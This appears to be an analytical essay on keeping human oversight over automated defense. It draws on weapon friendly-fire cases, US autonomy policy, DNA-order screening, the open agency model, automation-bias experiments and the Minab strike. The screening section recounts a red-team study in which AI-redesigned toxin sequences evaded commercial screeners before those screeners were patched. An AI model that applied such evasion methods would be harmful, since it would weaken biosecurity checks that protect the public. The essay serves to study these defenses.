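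Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault and said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the plane. Accounts of the tow cable's length ranged from about 100 meters to 2.5 miles, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese inquiry blamed human error that October, finding that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position and that the captain had not noticed the mistake.

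The main failure was therefore in supervision, but the envelope also let a gun with live ammunition fire near a friendly plane. A working block on firing toward the plane would have prevented the accident regardless of the officer's order. Phalanx later gained cameras that help its crews see what they are shooting at.

### Two friendly jets over Iraq and Kuwait

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply, so the Patriot crew fired in self-defense. The interceptor killed both men aboard the Tornado.

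The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that several failures contributed to the accident. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a plane descending to land could match them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have asked for a simpler, unencrypted reply, but its crew did not have the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio.

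The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to FlightGlobal, they had about a minute to decide while tracking up to 50 objects. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. CAPSS (2026), an Indian center for the study of air power, also argues for a deliberate pause, because nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. But a pause would have been dangerous if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, as the computer indicated.

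American investigators put more weight on the silent IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest the rules were wrong. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

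Ten days after that shootdown, on April 2, a Patriot unit near Karbala in Iraq shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same error and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered two launches.

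People at three posts took part in that decision, but their reports were not independent, since the second battery and the command center probably relied on the same misleading radar data as the first battery. Adding human approvals would therefore not necessarily have helped. The official summary did not explain why the jet looked like a missile. Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed.

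| Shootdown | Envelope | Classification | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-6E, 1996 | Allowed live fire near a friendly plane | Gun tracked the plane instead of the towed target | Main failure: order to fire came before anyone confirmed the plane's position |
| Tornado, 2003 | Self-defense rules allowed a launch on weak evidence | Main failure: broad criteria and a silent IFF | Crew lacked outside information and had learned to trust the software |
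| F/A-18, 2003 | No clear failure | Main failure: jet taken for a missile, cause unexplained | Three posts reinforced one another's mistake |

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. American air defense systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it had nine engagements amid 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

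Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. That would be an excellent error rate for most machines, but because of the base-rate problem, friendly aircraft still made up 18% of the targets Patriot hit, counting only the nine missiles and the two jets. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

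Later mistakes show how much that oversight depends on the people providing it. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group after mistaking it for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A senior officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* partly blamed the cruiser's lack of training with the rest of the group.

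During the 2026 war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* could not establish whether a Kuwaiti jet or a Patriot battery was responsible, so the case is weak evidence about automation.

### The American rules

The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage, which corresponds to a human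 on the loop.

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from these approvals if they defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are "time-critical" or large enough to overwhelm the defense. These weapons may target only equipment, not people. A weapon like Phalanx fits this exemption, but it must still pass tests and a legal review. Commanders need specific approval to use it outside the exempt categories.

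All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. A weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or request more instructions. In effect, the directive requires an operating envelope. But it does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it places no limits on software that defends a military network.

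Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for clearer terms, because armies sometimes keep stricter human control over a weapon than its design requires, even though it could act alone. The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how a commander uses it.

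The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to June 5, 2026, which put the deadline at September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

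Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that would require a way for operators to stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The register would help with the problem that made Patriot's record hard to judge. However, the office that would have to test these weapons against adaptive opponents faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

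### Why intruders are harder to fence in

An incoming missile has two features that make a narrow envelope workable. It is recognizable, because few harmless objects approach a ship at 300 meters a second just above the waves. It also threatens a particular place, so the defender can ignore everything heading elsewhere.

Passwords distinguish friend from foe on a network, as identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders do for aircraft, but attackers routinely steal them. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password looks like the employee who owns it. The intruder may also have no fixed destination and move through dozens of computers before choosing what to steal.

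Some digital attacks resemble missiles in that they are fast and easy to detect. Software that encrypts thousands of files in a few minutes, for example, is a good candidate for the preapproved isolation that some security operations centers already use.

Plots are much harder to recognize than incoming weapons. Buying chemicals, renting a van and studying a building are legal, and many people do them for ordinary reasons. They are dangerous when the person intends harm, and no sensor measures intention. Rogue software that copies itself between computers may have a recognizable pattern, but it could change that pattern, and defenders have no single point to protect. AI also recommends targets for attack under human command, and that task has no single point to protect either.

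An automated defense is harder to evade when it detects something the attack can't do without. A rocket has to follow a predictable arc to reach a town, and a thief who wants a company's data has to get it out somehow. A defense that responds to outgoing data would therefore be harder to avoid than one that responds to a particular piece of malware, although a patient thief could still try to avoid detection by sending the data out slowly.

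### How opponents adapt

Even missiles can evade a defense with a fixed envelope. In 2003 Iraq fired low-flying cruise missiles that Patriot could not handle, according to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003). A defense that identifies threats by their speed may also miss slow drones.

Attackers can also overwhelm a defense by sending more weapons than it can stop. Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting. Against ten missiles, it can fire two at each, so each missile has a 4% chance of getting through, and on average 0.4 do. Against 30 missiles, it can fire one at each of 20. On average four of those get through, along with the ten it can't fire at, for a total of 14. Russia makes such attacks cheaper by mixing decoys with its attack drones. A more capable agent in charge of the battery could choose better which missiles to ignore, but it would still have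 only 20 interceptors.

Defenders can broaden the criteria in advance to cover weapons they have not yet met, but this can increase the risk of misidentifying aircraft. The criteria that led to the Tornado's misidentification were broad because they covered missiles from around the world. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons might have missed a newly imported missile.

The alternative is to keep the envelope narrow and change it quickly. The 2023 directive requires evidence that people can reprogram an autonomous weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, at least for weapons that need senior approval. The people who change the profiles must know what the enemy has started to use. A new missile or drone usually takes months or years to build in quantity, but a network intruder can change methods in an afternoon. A network defense that relies on a fixed envelope therefore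 needs much faster updates than a missile defense, and whoever supplies those updates has the authority that the weapon lacks.

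## Biodefense functions as separate services

A virus evolves, but it can't plan as a network intruder can. It spreads by the same routes whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. Much of biodefense, the work of protecting people from dangerous germs and toxins, can therefore ignore the attacker. Separate organizations already do most of this work, so it is fairly easy to see what each part needs.

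| Function | Model of an attacker | Memory | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Slight: a check on who the customer is | Lists of dangerous sequences, records of orders | Holding or refusing an order |
| Watching sewage and clinics | None | Past levels of each pathogen | None; it raises an alert |
| Identifying a pathogen | None | A library of known genomes | None |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | None | Results of earlier experiments | None; regulators approve each product |
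| Clean air and masks | None | None | None beyond filtering the air |

Order screening comes closest to ordinary security work because its purpose is to stop a person.

### From order to decision

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online, and suppliers ship it within days. The DNA can carry the instructions for a protein, including a toxin, or for part of a virus. IFP, an American think tank, considers these orders the most promising place to intervene because each one reveals what someone wants and who wants it.

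Screening software compares each DNA order with curated lists of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software checks both the DNA and the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. It flags an order if the resemblance passes a set threshold, and clears most orders without human review. A person at the supplier reviews and decides on the flagged orders and, according to *CRC-Screen* (2026), sometimes asks the customer for a further statement. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

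People have to write the lists that screening software uses. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* notes that governments do not organize their databases of regulated agents by sequence. An industry group therefore built a shared sequence database, and in 2025 it set up a separate consortium to agree on what screeners should catch. The software operates within the limits set by the list and cannot add to it.

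The tools work well on known threats. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blind test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly.

Real attacks are so rare that almost every flag is a false alarm. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Suppose a supplier checks 10,000 sequences a day and its software wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would get about ten false alarms a day and might work for years without seeing an attack. Even a correct flag seldom means an attack, since vaccine researchers also order viral sequences. The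 software can judge whether a sequence is dangerous, but reviewers need information about the customer to tell whether the order is a threat.

### Testing the screeners with redesigned toxins

Screening relies on resemblance, which AI protein design tools can reduce. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began testing how much this mattered in late 2023 and published the results with colleagues in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available design models to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. The models changed each protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks, in ways meant to preserve its shape. The researchers then ran the DNA sequences for these versions through four commercial screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

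The DNA screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the altered proteins, and that detection of altered ricin sometimes fell to zero. Most of the developers then upgraded their software, which raised average detection to 72%.

Other accounts give a much higher detection rate after the upgrade. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* puts it at 97%, and Science News reports that the tools missed about 3%. Ticong reports that the upgraded tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs, so the 97% probably refers to those and the 72% to all designs, including many that would be unlikely to work.

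The upgrade was a bounded task that people managed from start to finish. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the team took ten months to develop a fix and distribute it to DNA suppliers worldwide. The team modeled its process on that of the emergency teams that handle newly discovered software flaws, and told only people who needed to know. Ten months would be far too slow for a network under attack, but the screeners could take that long because, as far as anyone knows, nobody was exploiting the gap.

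The study did not establish how dangerous the gap was. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig objected in heise's *Study* that the researchers had only predicted the danger on a computer, and that making such proteins still takes a great deal of expertise. Later laboratory work by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, supports her objection. They made altered versions of harmless proteins and found that a correct predicted shape did not guarantee a working protein. They concluded that current design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept its activity and escaped screening.

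A buyer might also order a gene in pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut 5,505 of the sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through the upgraded tools. Two of the four tools detected short fragments about as well as whole genes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

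This test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already detected when intact. It showed that cutting up a detectable design does not hide it, but revealed little about designs the tools had missed. Employees of screening companies and DNA suppliers helped write the paper, which makes its warning more persuasive that existing screeners will become ineffective if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble the originals.

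The proposed remedy is software that predicts what a protein does instead of what it looks like. Such a screener would need much more biological knowledge, but it would still finish its job by giving a verdict on one order. Wittmann and colleagues say that no version is ready for use yet.

### Law and practice at the end of 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that a determined laboratory could build a virus from ordered DNA fragments. A 2024 US framework asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious requests, and relied on them to declare that they were doing so.

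The White House replaced that framework on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that researchers with federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order above a short minimum length through a NIST-verified screener, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also try to get its own test orders past the screeners, which matters because real attacks are too rare to show whether screening works. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

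The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. This requirement is the closest existing arrangement to Drexler's idea of AI that monitors gene synthesis and intervenes, though the machine's standing authority is limited to refusing jobs.

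The rules do not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers who serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, the policy also does not require owners to replace synthesizers already in use. In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for its new duties. States with their own laboratories have no need to order from screened suppliers, and Endy had earlier warned, according to Ticong, that attention to software flaws could distract people from secret state weapons programs.

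Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening requirements. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the main groups of signatories). Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market-access requirements may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy.

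### Watching for outbreaks

If a dangerous pathogen gets past these controls, or arises naturally, the next task is to detect it. Health agencies test sewage because infected people shed many kinds of virus before they see a doctor, and some never see one. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis, and the authorities offered extra vaccinations to children in the city. In New York that year, nobody tested sewage for polio until a man in Rockland County became paralyzed. Tests on stored samples then found the virus in sewage collected weeks before he fell ill.

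A polio test finds only polio, but a laboratory can look for an unknown pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and checking for anything unfamiliar. In December 2019, Chinese laboratories did this with lung fluid from pneumonia patients in Wuhan and found a new coronavirus. Its genome became public on January 11, 2020, roughly a month after the first known patients fell ill. Sequencing identified the virus quickly, but only after doctors had noticed the outbreak and chosen whom to test.

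Sewage is a harder case because a new virus would make up a tiny share of what is in it. If a fraction *f* of the genetic fragments come from the virus, and a laboratory needs *n* of them to be confident, it must read about

*n*/*f*

fragments. Suppose it needs 100 and the virus supplies one in ten million. The laboratory then has to read a billion fragments from each sample. It could cut the bill by reading only 100 million, but it would have to wait until the virus was ten times as common. If infections double every four days, that takes about 13 days.

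False alarms are the other problem. Suppose a program tests 100 sites every day and one test in 1,000 raises a false alarm. That makes about 36 false alarms a year, while a real pandemic comes perhaps once in a decade or more. Confirming each alarm with a second sample would add a day's delay and, if the errors were independent, cut false alarms to about one in 27 years. The errors often would not be independent, because a harmless virus that nobody has catalogued will still be in the sewage the next day. Steady growth over several weeks distinguishes a dangerous new virus from a harmless one. The system therefore needs a memory, but a table of counts is enough, and it never has to guess at anyone's intentions.

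Identification can also fail because there is no procedure for it. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard way to identify it.

### Designing vaccines and drugs

A design service takes a pathogen's genome or one of its surface proteins and returns candidate treatments, without needing to know who released the pathogen. AI already helps with this. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have designed proteins that attach to influenza virus and to the virus that causes Covid-19, which could lead to new drugs, and that designed proteins can also capture a pathogen from a sample so that a test can detect it.

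Design is a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled on the sequence of its Covid vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after the genome appeared, with help from years of research on related viruses. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, and American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. Instant design would have shortened the 11 months from genome to authorization by less than 1%. Better design could still help if it made the first candidate more likely to succeed.

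*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) similarly argues for investing in the slow steps. Feldman and Feldman tested three AI tools that predict whether two proteins will bind, using well-studied viruses and the human proteins they attach to. The tools missed many known pairs, even though their training had included many of the same viruses. The paper concludes that filters built on such predictions are unreliable, and that governments should put more effort into rapid laboratory testing and factories that can switch products quickly.

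The most important limit on a design service is who may use it. The 2025 *Science* study produced its disguised toxins with openly available tools that also have medical uses. Such tools can be dangerous without goals of their own because a person can use them to cause harm.

### Protection that needs no information

Clean air and masks work without any detection at all. A standard model of airborne infection, the Wells–Riley equation, gives the chance that someone in a shared room catches a disease as

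*P* = 1 − e^(−*k*/*V*),

where *V* is the rate at which clean air enters the room and *k* combines everything else, such as how much virus infected people breathe out and how long everyone stays. If the chance is 30%, tripling the supply of clean air cuts it to about 11%. Filtering the air works in the same way as bringing in fresh air. If an infected person would normally infect two others, and better air and masks together prevent 60% of those infections, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones and the outbreak shrinks.

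The equation applies to natural and engineered viruses alike. An air filter can run for years with no model, memory or network connection, so an attacker has nothing to mislead. Like software with mathematically proven security, it protects only against the route it covers. Filters do nothing about contaminated food, and masks help only the people who wear them.

### Where the attacker matters again

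Biodefense needs a model of the attacker wherever a person can choose how to evade it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that none would see the whole. The fragment study did not test this, because the researchers submitted all the pieces of each sequence together as one order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that benchtop machines can bypass any monitoring across orders.

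Suppliers can detect an order split among them only by pooling their records, much as separate services would have to pool evidence of an intruder who crosses several domains. The pooled system would need a long memory and wide access to information, but no goal beyond matching fragments. Privacy is the harder obstacle, since the suppliers compete and their customers' designs are often trade secrets.

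An attacker may also shop around for the weakest supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. By 2030, it hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants policies that leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Random patrols also rely on uncertainty, and in both cases people can reason about the attacker once, when they design the system.

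Attribution, the work of finding out who caused an outbreak, is entirely about the attacker. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a deterrent. Attribution is slow and uncertain. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, a government scientist who died before facing charges. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. AI could help compare genomes, but investigators also have to weigh motive, opportunity and the chance that someone planted the evidence. They can take months to reach a judgment, so they have little reason to hand it to a machine.

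Quarantine decisions have to come sooner. Suppose closing a city for a week costs $1 billion and a single alarm has a 1% chance of being real. Under the rule that security centers can use for isolating computers, closing the city is justified only if it would prevent more than $99 billion in losses. If a second test raises the chance to 90%, the threshold falls to about $110 million. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows by about 19% during a one-day wait for that test, which is serious but leaves public authorities time to decide. The calculation changes if someone released the pathogen on purpose, because that person may do it again elsewhere and officials have to plan for that as well as for the disease.

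## Keeping the goals of defense in human institutions

A health agency can hold the goal of fighting epidemics for decades and change its methods as it learns, though the software it uses may only read genomes or count cases. Defense in general could work the same way. Military commands, computer emergency teams, health agencies and courts would hold the goals, keep the long-term memory and adapt their methods, while AI systems did bounded tasks for them.

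Under this proposal, defense as a whole is still goal-directed, but no single machine has to be. The proposal therefore depends on whether people can make the decisions left to them well enough and fast enough.

### The open agency model

The clearest form of the idea is what Drexler calls an "open agency", in which people supply the goal and separate systems make the plans and carry them out. A hospital recovering from an intrusion might divide the work this way. Drexler contrasts an open agency with a unitary agent, a single system that has its own goal, makes its own plans and carries them out.

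| Role | Who fills it | What it does for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Managers | Ask for the wards to be running again within a week, at a stated cost |
| Propose | Several AI models | Write competing recovery plans |
| Criticize | Other AI models | Look for errors, hidden costs and unsafe steps |
| Choose | Managers | Pick a plan, change it or ask for more |
| Carry out | AI agents with set tasks | Rebuild particular servers by a deadline |
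| Report | Independent monitors | Compare the result with the plan, so that managers can revise it |

The planning models take their goal from each request, and people can inspect the plans before anything happens. Shah saw the same safeguard in separating a planner from an executor. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler notes that one very capable model could fill any or all of these roles. But a hospital that used the same model as planner and critic would lose much of the benefit of separating the roles, since the model would tend to make the same mistakes in both.

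Drexler thinks the open agency model fits best where a task needs many skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. For narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving, he thinks a single agent can be efficient and unproblematic. Rebuilding a network is like building a factory, while stopping a missile is like driving. So even on Drexler's account, an open agency would leave the fastest part of defense to a narrow automatic system and would decide what that system may do.

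A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model*, the post that sets out the idea, objects that a system of well-behaved parts can still produce outcomes nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. The reader adds that organizations can be very hard to turn from their goals, citing corporations and totalitarian regimes. This is a fair criticism of any claim that dividing the work makes goals easy to change. People may be able to give a planning model a new goal in a second while the staff, budgets and contracts around it keep serving the old one. Human institutions had this problem long before AI, though, and people have some experience of managing it through elections, audits and courts.

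### What an institution has to do itself

The institution keeps four jobs. It sets the aims, including what losses to accept. It allots money, staff and equipment, because an AI planner that could raise its own budget would have no limit on resources. It revises the limits on its automatic systems. It also answers for errors, because a court can question or punish an official but cannot usefully do either to a program.

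Most security and defense work happens before or after an attack, so machine speed matters less than it seems. Where an official has to act first, the law can require a check soon afterward. American law lets the attorney general order emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but the government must apply to a special court within seven days. A federal declaration of a public health emergency lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it. Later checks suit actions that someone can still stop or undo, such as surveillance, but not missile strikes.

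Revising limits is the hardest job to do in time, because a limit may need to change in the middle of an attack. Suppose the software guarding a network is allowed to isolate up to 20 computers, and an infection has already spread to 20 and is doubling every ten minutes. It will reach 40 computers in ten minutes and 1,280 in an hour. A duty officer who can raise the limit within ten minutes can still contain the damage, but an hour's wait for a committee would be too long. The institution can prepare by deciding in advance who may raise the limit, by how much and for how long.

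Although an hour's delay may ruin the defense of a network, it may prevent great harm in a confrontation between nuclear powers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists the sidestepping of "human firebreaks to escalation" among the risks of using AI in nuclear affairs. These firebreaks are points at which a person can decline to go further.

### Measuring trust in a machine's advice

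An institution keeps control only if its people can disagree with the machines. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They warn that this bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a military aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or wholly hidden.

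In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answers.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the adviser should have contradicted them in about half the rounds. If people seldom abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

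How often people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. In the statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. It also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores.

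Switching is an imperfect measure of bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice from a well-tested system would often have been sensible. The low switching rate among the best informed could mean that they rejected bad advice or advice in general. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which favors the first explanation.

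The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that soldiers would have no reason to identify aircraft differently, but real crews train for the task, work under orders and may die if they hesitate. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge changes how people use a machine's advice, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a trained crew would accept a wrong answer.

### The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down

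People can also make mistakes by overlooking correct information from a machine. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired about seven minutes after takeoff.

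The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. Crew members told the captain that it was descending toward them. The large display screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare altitude readings during the battle to find out. Navy investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort accurate data.

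The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and trusted a wrong computer classification. Teaching crews to doubt the computer might have helped in 2003 but could have made things worse in 1988. In both cases, the person who approved the launch lacked a clear view of the one fact that mattered. Better displays and a direct link to civilian air traffic control would have helped the captain of the *Vincennes* more than another layer of approval.

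### Maven and the school in Minab

The 2026 war with Iran provided a much larger case of software proposing and people choosing. The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit could best strike a target and proposed how. Maven is not a defensive system, because it helps commanders attack, but the military that uses it has the same four jobs.

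American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, according to KEYT, a California television station.

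The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike by November 26. An official told reporters in July that investigators had submitted the findings in April to Central Command, which ran the war, and that commanders then wanted to look further because the failures went back years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

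The public's information therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers thought the site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, with reviews by military lawyers. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. On this account, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

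Later reports gave the software a larger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unpublished review also cited staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

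Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude model was reportedly used in Maven at the time, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

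These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because analysts could have put the compound on a list years ago and Maven could have recommended it from that list on the day of the strike. According to most of the accounts, the intelligence was out of date, and according to several, somebody had the correct information or had warned that the old information needed checking. None of them establishes what the software showed the last reviewer or how long that person looked at it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike is much better evidence of a failure to keep records current than of software overriding human decisions.

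That failure occurred in one of the slow jobs. The military had years to recheck the compound, so the speed of the war cannot explain the omission, though speed did allow a thousand strikes from an old list within a day.

### When approval becomes a formality

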